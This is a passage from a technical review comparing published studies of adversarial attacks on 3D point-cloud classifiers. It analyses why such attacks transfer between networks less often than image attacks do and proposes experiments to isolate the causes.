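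Liu, Zhang and colleagues calculated the rates both ways on the full ModelNet40 test set. The table gives their results on DGCNN, with PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18. DGCNN mislabelled 9.0% of the unaltered objects. The KNN attack also penalises moving points away from their neighbours.

| Attack | Any wrong label (%) | New mistakes on objects the victim had right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 12.2 | 4.2 |
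| KNN | 17.4 | 10.7 |
| AdvPC | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| AOF | 32.7 | 29.4 |

On the looser count, AOF looks less than three times as effective as 3D-Adv. On the stricter one, it is seven times as effective.

### Rates in 2026

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) compares eight earlier attacks with a new one, CoSA. CoSA changes a compressed description of the object instead of moving its points directly. An autoencoder turns the point cloud into 384 numbers, which the attack rewrites as a mixture of a few prototypes, or typical examples of the object's category. The attack then shifts the prototypes along only three directions and decodes the result into a new point cloud.

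The table gives success rates in percent, with PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18. PointMamba is a recent network that processes the points as a sequence. CFG is the attack of Pang and colleagues. The last column compares the average L2 size of the perturbations on ModelNet40 with that of 3D-Adv.

| Attack | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PCT, ModelNet40 | PointMamba, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | Relative size |
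|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 1 |
| KNN | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 49.3 | 5 |
| AdvPC | 22.4 | 16.3 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 9 |
| AOF | 29.4 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 44.8 | 15 |
| PF-Attack | 24.8 | 23.4 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 26 |
| CFG | 39.3 | 30.4 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 34 |
| CoSA | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 25 |

CoSA fools DGCNN and PointMamba more than half the time. Most of its advantage comes from the prototypes. Its success rate on DGCNN was 27.4% with neither the prototypes nor the restricted directions, and 52.3% with the prototypes alone. With other surrogates, CoSA's success rates on ModelNet40 ranged from 33.2% to 74.3%.

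The attacks have the same budget but make perturbations of very different sizes. Raising ε from 0.18 to 0.45 changed 3D-Adv's rate on DGCNN only from 1.4% to 1.5%, which suggests that the attack rarely came near either limit. The attacks that transfer best also move the points much further, so larger perturbations may explain part of their lead. They cannot explain all of it, because CoSA transfers better than CFG with smaller perturbations.

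The DGCNN column also seems to mix two ways of counting. The 1.4% for 3D-Adv is too low to include DGCNN's ordinary errors. But the figures for KNN and AdvPC exactly match those of Hamdi and colleagues, which do include them, and AOF's 29.4% matches the stricter figure of Liu, Zhang and colleagues. If these numbers come from the earlier papers, KNN's 6.0% may reflect no transfer at all, and the fair comparison for AOF's 29.4% is AdvPC's 14.8%.

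The success rates against defended victims are also hard to interpret. When DGCNN discarded a random subset of the points before classifying, 3D-Adv's apparent success rate rose from 1.4% to 11.9%. Discarding points can itself cause mistakes, and these figures may also include errors DGCNN would make without an attack. With the same defense, CoSA's rate stayed about the same, at 58.2%. Adversarial training of DGCNN lowered CoSA's rate to 30.1%.

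### Studies that confirm or contradict the low rates

An earlier paper from the same group found low transfer rates on two other collections of computer-designed objects, ModelNet10 and ShapeNet Part. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) counted only objects that the victim had labelled correctly before the attack. The paper's attack, MAT-Adv, describes an object by 128 spheres that fill it, then shifts and resizes the spheres. At each step it leaves a random half of them unchanged to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. The table shows the percentage of attacks on PointNet that fooled DGCNN at ε = 0.18.

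| Attack | ModelNet10 | ShapeNet Part | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 5.2 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| AOF | 8.8 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| PF-Attack | 19.1 | 10.4 | 39.1 |
| MAT-Adv | 24.8 | 29.0 | 44.9 |

3D-Adv's transfer rate was only 1.4% on ModelNet10 and 1.3% on ShapeNet Part. MAT-Adv's rates on these datasets rose to 49.6% and 48.0% at ε = 0.45 with weaker penalties on the size of the change.

Even the older studies found some high transfer rates. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues used DGCNN as the surrogate, AdvPC fooled PointNet++ 60.0% of the time and AOF 69.6%, not counting ordinary errors. Transfer in the reverse direction was weaker, as it often is with images. With PointNet++ as the surrogate, AOF fooled DGCNN only 33.3% of the time. PointNet was the hardest network to fool, and AOF succeeded against it at most 14.0% of the time with any of the other three networks as the surrogate.

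Pang and colleagues found even higher rates on PointNet++. Like FIA on images, their attack, CFG, disrupts the middle-layer features most important to the surrogate's predictions. Examples crafted on PointNet at ε = 0.18 fooled two versions of PointNet++ 72.6% and 80.6% of the time. Without the part of the attack that targets these features, the rates were 11.6% and 15.8%. CFG's success rate on six newer networks ranged from 29.2% to 68.1%.

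Published results conflict most clearly on 3D-Adv. In *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) report that 3D-Adv examples made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 16.9% of the time and PCT 28.5% of the time on ModelNet40. The corresponding rates in the CoSA comparison were 1.4% and 4.9%. Ordinary errors might account for 6 to 9 points of the 16.9% DGCNN figure, but not all of it. Tang, Du and colleagues also tuned each attack to fool its surrogate as often as possible, rather than giving every attack the same ε, so their perturbations may have been larger than those in the CoSA comparison.

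In the same tests, a plain iterated gradient attack fooled DGCNN 39.5% of the time and PCT 55.0% of the time. Simple attacks on point clouds can thus transfer about as often as simple attacks on images, though without a common perturbation budget it is unclear how far the points had to move.

The paper's own attack, CageAttack, smoothly bends an object by enclosing it in a coarse mesh and moving the mesh's corners. It fooled DGCNN 68.6% of the time and PCT 43.8%. Ten people compared versions of 100 objects made by five attacks, and chose CageAttack's version as the most plausible 64% of the time. People might still notice the bending if they saw the original object.

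### Higher rates on scanned objects

Nearly every attack in the CoSA comparison transferred better from PointNet to DGCNN on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. KNN's transfer rate differed most, at 6.0% on ModelNet40 and 49.3% on ScanObjectNN. Pang and colleagues found the same pattern and attributed it to the victim models' poor performance on real scans, not to stronger attacks.

Tang, Gao and colleagues excluded the victims' ordinary errors, and all four attacks in their table still transferred best on ScanObjectNN, so those errors do not seem to cause the whole increase. They suggest that networks classify noisy, incomplete scans by smaller margins, so even a weak perturbation can change the label. Random shifts of the same size would test this explanation. If it is right, the shifts should also cause many more mistakes on the scans than on the computer-designed objects.

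### Chosen labels

Targeted attacks on point clouds almost never transfer. With DGCNN as the surrogate and ε = 0.18, the four attacks tested by Liu, Zhang and colleagues made PointNet, PointNet++ or PointConv (a convolutional network for point clouds) give the chosen label at most 4.1% of the time. AOF's targeted version made PointNet++ mislabel 86.4% of the objects but produced the chosen label for only 3.3%. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the 39 wrong labels, the chosen label would have come up for 2.2% of the objects.

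However, the targeted attacks caused more mistakes than the untargeted ones. The targeted version of 3D-Adv, the attack with the lowest transfer rates in most of these studies, made PointNet++ mislabel 55.6% of the objects, compared with 13.6% for the untargeted version (both figures include ordinary errors). This is probably because reaching one particular label takes a larger change than reaching the nearest wrong one.

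## Why point cloud attacks transfer less than image attacks

Xiang and colleagues found that their attacks on PointNet hardly fooled other networks. They argued that their algorithms would work on any 3D model, so the low transfer might come from special properties of the models themselves. But their attacks also made the smallest changes that worked, two of the four victim networks had a different design from the surrogate, and the training data contained clean shapes with no colour or texture. Any of these factors could lower transfer, and most studies have changed several of them at once.

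### Attacks that stay too small

3D-Adv, the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, is a minimum-distortion attack, and the alignment formula implies that such attacks rarely transfer unless the victim's decision boundary is much closer to the object than the surrogate's. The boundaries of the common point cloud networks seem to be about equally far away. In *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Liu and Hu (2021) report that 3D-Adv needs an average L2 distance of 0.303 on PointNet, 0.325 on PointNet++ and 0.333 on DGCNN to succeed every time. We would therefore expect a transfer rate of roughly a few percent even if point clouds were no different from images. This is an inference from averages, since these studies did not measure the angle between the networks' gradients.

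Published comparisons obscure the problem by giving every attack the same budget of 0.18 or 0.45 per coordinate. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.30 can move at most two of a cloud's 3,072 coordinates by 0.18, and none by 0.45, so the budget rarely constrains a typical 3D-Adv perturbation. When Tang, Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 0.18 to 0.45 on ModelNet40, 3D-Adv's transfer rate changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for any of the twelve pairs of networks. On ShapeNet Part, Tang, Gao and colleagues found that its rate from PointNet to DGCNN rose only from 1.3% to 1.6%. CFG, which moves the points much further, gained far more from the larger budget, rising from 30.4% to 48.6% on the transformer PCT.

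AOF, the low-frequency attack of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, also transfers better with a larger budget. It already worked well on its own surrogates at a budget of 0.04, but its transfer kept rising up to 0.18, the largest budget in that test. The same happens with image attacks, where fooling other models can take a much larger perturbation than fooling the surrogate.

The direction in which the points move evidently matters as well as the distance. Pang and colleagues ran a version of CFG on PointNet with neither the penalty on distance nor the term that targets important features. It fooled DGCNN 0.2% of the time at a budget of 0.18 and 1.0% at 0.45. Restoring only the feature term raised the rates to 37.5% and 53.3%. Pang and colleagues did not report how far the points moved in the weaker version, so it may still have stopped soon after PointNet changed its label. But Liu, Zhang and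 colleagues gave 3D-Adv a loss margin of 30, which normally makes an attack continue until the wrong label is well ahead. It still caused new mistakes on only 4.2% of the objects that DGCNN had labelled correctly.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, asked whether the networks or the attacks caused the lower transfer. They ran gradient attacks on three networks, with and without momentum, and limited the Chamfer distance to 0.03. The table gives the victim's accuracy in percent before and after each attack, on objects where the attack had fooled the surrogate.

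| Surrogate and victim | Plain gradient: before, after | Momentum: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet to PointNet++ | 94.6, 94.2 | 80.3, 5.5 |
| PointNet to DGCNN | 88.6, 87.0 | 90.1, 4.8 |
| PointNet++ to PointNet | 89.8, 83.0 | 91.4, 2.3 |
| PointNet++ to DGCNN | 84.4, 81.6 | 93.7, 2.8 |
| DGCNN to PointNet | 92.6, 87.5 | 80.8, 9.1 |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 95.9, 94.6 | 71.2, 19.7 |

On the same networks and under the same limit, the plain attack lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the momentum attack lowered it by 51 to 91 points. Taken at face value, this means nothing about the networks prevents transfer.

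There are reasons to be cautious about the large gain from momentum that Zhang and colleagues reported. Momentum only roughly doubled transfer between image networks in the tests of Dong and colleagues, and even CoSA, the strongest attack in the January 2026 comparison, fools DGCNN only 55.1% of the time with examples made on PointNet. The accuracies before the attack also show that the momentum and plain attacks were tested on different sets of objects. And the momentum attack may have distorted the objects far more than the plain one, because the Chamfer distance that Zhang and colleagues used compares each altered point only with the nearest original one. A point that slides along the surface onto another point's position adds nothing to this distance. If every point moved to the position of one original point, the object would disappear and the distance would be zero. Zhang and colleagues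 did not report a measure that would show how much each attack distorted the objects.

Other experiments also suggest that the choice of attack matters. In the tests of Tang, Du and colleagues, most attacks transferred less than 20% of the time, while MeshAttack, Mani-ADV and CageAttack reached up to 70% for some pairs of networks. The methods that improve transfer are also similar to those that work for images. Pang and colleagues tried disrupting features at four different layers of DGCNN and found that attacks on the second layer transferred best. They suggest that the first layer has not yet learned the important features and that the later ones are too specific to the surrogate. Liu and Hu train a small network to undo the attack as well as it can by rotating, shifting and shearing the cloud, and then look for perturbations that survive these changes. This is a learned version of the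 random resizing used on images. If similar methods help in both cases, plain attacks on point clouds and on images probably fail to transfer for the same reason, which is overfitting to the surrogate.

### PointNet's critical points

Xiang and colleagues guessed that PointNet owed part of its resistance to max pooling, the step that keeps only the highest value of each feature. The table shows this step for an invented cloud of four points and three features.

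| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Value kept | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Only A and B affect the result, and researchers call such points critical points. Deleting C and D would not change the result, nor would moving them, unless one of their values exceeded a maximum. The gradient is therefore zero for C and D, so the first step of an attack moves only A and B.

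A second PointNet with different starting weights may learn other features, for which C and D supply the highest values. It would then ignore small movements of A and B. This could explain why shifted points seldom fool even another PointNet, but no one has checked this inference. A comparison in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2021) complicates the explanation, because the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues moved 967 of the 1,024 points. Other points probably become critical as the first ones move, so the attack spreads to them too.

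Max pooling also lets a single point change the pooled value a lot. If the attacker moves D so that its first feature rises from 0.2 to 2.2, the pooled value rises from 0.9 to 2.2. In a network that averaged the feature over 1,024 points, the same move would raise the average by only about 0.002.

Tan and Kotthaus tested this by letting an attack move only one point. They retrained PointNet with four kinds of pooling and used an attribution method to count how many points contributed positively to the chosen label.

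| Pooling | Accuracy on clean objects (%) | Success of the one-point attack (%) | Points supporting the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1 | 98.7 | 397 |
| Average | 83.8 | 44.8 | 719 |
| Sum | 76.7 | 16.7 | 868 |
| Median | 74.5 | 0.9 | 548 |

PointNet with max pooling relies on fewer points and is much easier to fool by moving one of them. The attack has a low success rate against median pooling because the median ignores extreme values. It moves the point by about 0.85 on average, which is a large change in a space where objects run from −1 to 1. More importantly, these are white-box results. Tan and Kotthaus did not test whether attacks transfer better between versions of PointNet that use average pooling. That would be the most direct test of the guess by Xiang and colleagues.

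### Sampling and neighbour graphs

PointNet++ selects a spread-out subset of points by farthest-point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. It then groups the remaining points around the selected ones. Moving one point slightly can change the selection. Suppose four points lie on a line at positions 0, 4.9, 5.2 and 10, and the network selects three, starting from 0. It adds 10 and then 4.9, because the point at 4.9 is 4.9 away from the nearest selected point, while the one at 5.2 is only 4.8 away. If an attack shifts the point at 4.9 to 4.7, the network selects 5.2 instead, and the groups change too.

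DGCNN makes similar choices when it links each point to its nearest neighbours, which it does again in every layer. PointNet makes neither kind of choice, so its gradient contains no information about what would change these choices in other models. An attack computed on PointNet may change them, but only by accident.

Grouping also spreads a point's influence over its neighbours. To fool PointNet++ by moving one point, Tan and Kotthaus had to move it about 16 units, nearly 20 times as far as for PointNet, and for DGCNN about twice as far. One-point attacks made on PointNet had little effect on the other two networks, which they attribute to the grouping.

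An attack's success depends on the exact set of points, even within a single network. Zhang and colleagues attacked PointNet by computing its gradient on 100 random subsets of 500 points at every step and following the average gradient. With a Chamfer limit of 0.05, this attack lowered PointNet's accuracy only from 89.2% to 87.8%, whereas the plain attack lowered it to 9.3%. They suggest that perturbations transfer poorly between versions of the same object with different numbers of points, so the gradients point in different directions and largely cancel.

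Results from Tang, Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They attacked PointNet with a budget of 0.18, then removed random points from the attacked point clouds before PointNet classified them. The table shows the attacks' success rates after this removal and their transfer rates to DGCNN, both in percent.

| Attack | PointNet after random removal | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 26.6 | 1.4 |
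| KNN | 35.7 | 6.0 |
| PF-Attack | 53.2 | 24.8 |
| AdvPC | 60.5 | 22.4 |
| AOF | 63.9 | 29.4 |
| CFG | 75.3 | 39.3 |
| CoSA | 95.2 | 55.1 |

The two columns rank the attacks almost identically. An attack that depends on the exact points seems to fail both when some are removed and when another network processes them differently. Larger perturbations may account for part of the pattern, though AdvPC withstands the removal better than PF-Attack even though its perturbation is about a third as large. The 3D-Adv figure is doubtful, because the corresponding rate at a budget of 0.45 is 1.6%, and changing a budget the attack hardly uses should make no difference. Either figure is far below the 100% that 3D-Adv achieves when all the points remain.

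### Whether networks depend on the same points

Pang and colleagues marked the 200 most important points for each of several networks. The points overlapped and clustered on the same parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. This suggests that low transfer isn't explained by networks relying on different parts, but Pang and colleagues compared examples only by eye and did not measure the overlap.

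In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) ranked each point by how much the loss would change if the point moved towards the centre of the object, which approximates removing it. They then deleted the 100 highest-ranked points and tested four networks on the remaining points. The table gives error rates in percent, including mistakes the networks would have made without the deletions.

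| Victim | 100 random points removed | PointNet's top 100 removed | The victim's own top 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 11.7 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| DGCNN | 10.2 | 17.0 | 25.5 |
| PointConv | 11.0 | 15.6 | 22.0 |

Deleting the points most important to PointNet did between 40% and 80% as much damage to other networks as deleting those networks' own most important points, after subtracting the effect of random deletion. Deleting the points most important to PointNet++ or PointConv did little or no more damage to PointNet than random deletion. PointNet's error rate was 40.0% without its own top 100 points, 13.8% without 100 random points, 14.2% without PointNet++'s top 100 and 11.9% without PointConv's. The other networks therefore depend on many of the points that PointNet needs, but PointNet can do without most of theirs, which fits the finding that PointNet is usually the hardest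 of the common networks to fool by transfer.

Naderi and colleagues also predicted the important points from geometry alone, using measurements such as a point's distance from the centre and its distance from the average of its neighbours. For sets of 200 points, the prediction matched more than half of the important ones. Deleting 100 predicted points came within about 4 percentage points of the white-box attack on every network except PointNet, where it fell 18 percentage points short. The researchers conclude that which points are important depends partly on the shape itself, not only on the network or the training data. Their formula used weights fitted to the scores of three networks, but the weights were similar for all three.

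Point cloud networks therefore overlap a fair amount in which parts of an object are vulnerable, but they may overlap much less in which direction a point must move to fool them. Deleting a point removes the same information from every network's input, whereas the direction chosen for a shift of 0.01 depends on the features the surrogate has learned. If so, small shifts should transfer worse than deletions of equal strength, but these studies did not test this.

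### The variety of architectures

Point cloud networks differ from one another more than most convolutional networks do, but these differences explain very little of the low transfer of attacks that shift points slightly. The shifted points of Xiang and colleagues seldom fooled even a PointNet with a different random start, and their success rates on PointNet++ and DGCNN were less than 4 percentage points lower. The change of design can account for at most that small additional drop.

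Transfer of larger changes depends heavily on the victim's design. Three added clusters fooled the second PointNet roughly three times as often as DGCNN and five times as often as PointNet++. One possible reason is that PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over the whole cloud, so a cluster beside the object can supply those values, while PointNet++ and DGCNN process the cluster mostly as a separate neighbourhood. The attack also placed the clusters according to PointNet's critical points, which favours victims that pool in the same way.

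However, a shared design does not guarantee transfer. Pang and colleagues list results for two versions of PointNet++, one that groups points at several scales and one that uses a single scale. 3D-Adv examples made on the multi-scale version fooled the single-scale version 28.4% of the time and DGCNN 11.2% of the time. The single-scale version seems easier to fool, since examples made on DGCNN fooled it even more often, 31.2% of the time. Examples made on the single-scale version fooled the multi-scale one only 9.6% of the time. CoSA succeeded at least a third of the time between any two of four very different networks, so variety lowers transfer but does not prevent it.

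### Shapes without colour or texture

Shared non-robust features may cause much of the transfer between image networks. These features help predict the label, but a tiny change can reverse them. ImageNet contains more than a million training photographs, full of textures of this kind. ModelNet40 has 9,843 training objects, each a set of positions, and these clean shapes may offer fewer non-robust features.

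Liu, Zhang and colleagues built AOF on a related idea, that the fine detail of a shape consists of "noisy" features specific to each model. They cite Ilyas and colleagues for the distinction, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained image networks share many of their fragile features. Both could be right if fine detail is less useful for classifying 3D shapes than photographs. In support of this, the networks labelled most of the training objects correctly from their coarse shape alone, though that does not show that the fine detail is useless or that each network uses it differently.

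None of these studies tested the hypothesis itself. A good test would be to repeat the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with point clouds. If the new network learned little about clean objects, that would mean useful fragile features are scarce in point clouds, or at least hard for a second network to learn.

The small size of ModelNet40 probably does not fully explain the weaker transfer. Attacks generally transfer better on ScanObjectNN, which has only slightly more training examples (11,416 scans). ScanObjectNN also has fewer categories and noisier data, and networks classify its scans less accurately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single property of the data.

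Experiments on MNIST come closer to holding the data fixed, because researchers can present the same digits as images or as points. Xiang and colleagues found that FGSM images made on LeNet hardly affected PointNet, but converting the images to black and white had already removed most of the attack. LeNet's accuracy on the black-and-white images was 75.4% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, but fell to 28.0% when the limit was 0.5. This sudden drop would be expected if the conversion rounds each pixel at half brightness, because a black pixel raised by 0.4 would turn black again. At 0.5, PointNet still labelled 63.8% of the digits correctly. Its advantage over LeNet may come partly from the network itself and partly from seeing only 256 sampled points.

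Zhang and colleagues ran a version that keeps the shades of grey. They turned every pixel into a point, with its position as x and y and brightness as z, so the perturbation survives the conversion. Attacks that made a convolutional network mislabel every digit left PointNet 98.9% accurate. In the other direction, an attack that reduced PointNet's accuracy to 21% reduced the convolutional network's from 99.1% to 60.8%. The second result probably overstates transfer, because points that move off the grid leave gaps when the cloud is converted back to an image, and the researchers admit that these images look unnatural.

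Both networks learned from the same digits, so a lack of texture in the data cannot explain why PointNet resisted the attacks. But the result does not show that PointNet is robust. Tan and Kotthaus objected to Xiang and colleagues' experiment because an attack aimed at a 2D convolutional network may be weak against a network designed for points, and the same objection applies here. Neither study measured how often attacks transfer between two PointNets, or between two convolutional networks, trained on these digits.

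### How large the gap is

A budget of 16/255 limits how much a colour may change, while a budget of 0.18 limits how far a point may move. A network may be far more sensitive to one kind of change than to the other, so the two budgets may not be comparable even when both are expressed as a share of the available range.

A fairer comparison uses the smallest change that fools the surrogate. By this measure, early point cloud attacks look much less unusual. Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack fooled a second PointNet 5.5% of the time, and Szegedy and colleagues' minimum-distortion attack fooled a second digit network of the same design 5.9% of the time. The much higher rate of 45.3% between two ResNet-50s came from an attack that kept using its perturbation budget after the surrogate's label had changed. *FlyHack* found 29% transfer between small convolutional networks at the minimal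 size, but from only 24 outcomes.

The next table roughly compares transfer at two perturbation sizes. The image figures come from the five ImageNet networks of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), and the point cloud figures come from attacks made on PointNet and then tested on DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba. "Much larger" means more than 11 times the typical change for images, and 25 to 34 times the length of 3D-Adv's perturbations for point clouds.

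| Size of the attack | Image networks (%) | Point cloud networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the smallest that fools the surrogate | 0–16 | 1–5 |
| Much larger | 61–95 | 30–63 |

Some of the gap remains at the larger size, even though the image attack was plain and the point cloud attacks, CFG and CoSA, were designed to transfer. But all five image networks were convolutional. In the February 2026 benchmark, plain I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled the four transformers only 12% of the time on average. The plain gradient attack that Tang, Du and colleagues tested transferred much better from PointNet to DGCNN and PCT, though the changes had no common size limit.

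The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice between images and point clouds. Nampoothiry and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Topo-ADV transferred from PointNet to DGCNN 22.9% of the time, less than half CoSA's rate at the same nominal budget. A single figure for how much worse point cloud attacks transfer would mostly reflect which attacks and networks were tested.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

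Researchers could turn each object in a set into both a grey rendered image and a point cloud, so that image and point cloud networks learn the same categories from the same shapes. They would train several copies of each network from different random weights and attack them all with the same algorithm. For each object, they would find the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, then test perturbations 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as large. They would count only objects that the victim had labelled correctly and include random perturbations of equal size as a control.

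From there, they could change one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that stop too early | The size of the attack, as a multiple of the smallest that works | Images and point clouds transfer equally well at the same multiple |
| Max pooling | Average pooling in both the surrogate and the victim | Transfer between two PointNets rises |
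| Sampling and grouping | The same fixed groups of points in every network | Transfer from PointNet to PointNet++ and DGCNN rises |
| Variety of architectures | A victim with the surrogate's design | Most of the gap disappears |
| Lack of texture | Colour and texture added to both the images and the points | Transfer rises for both kinds of network |

Several of these causes may matter at once, and some changes have side effects. In Tan and Kotthaus's tests, for example, average pooling lowered PointNet's accuracy by 3.3 points, and a less accurate victim may be easier to fool for that reason alone. To rule out such side effects, researchers would need to compare victims that are equally accurate and equally hard to fool in a white-box attack.

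A smaller version of the experiment would need only MNIST and the method Zhang and colleagues used to convert its digits to point clouds. If attacks set to the same multiple of the smallest successful change transferred well between two convolutional networks but not between two PointNets trained on the same digits, the data could not be the reason for the difference.
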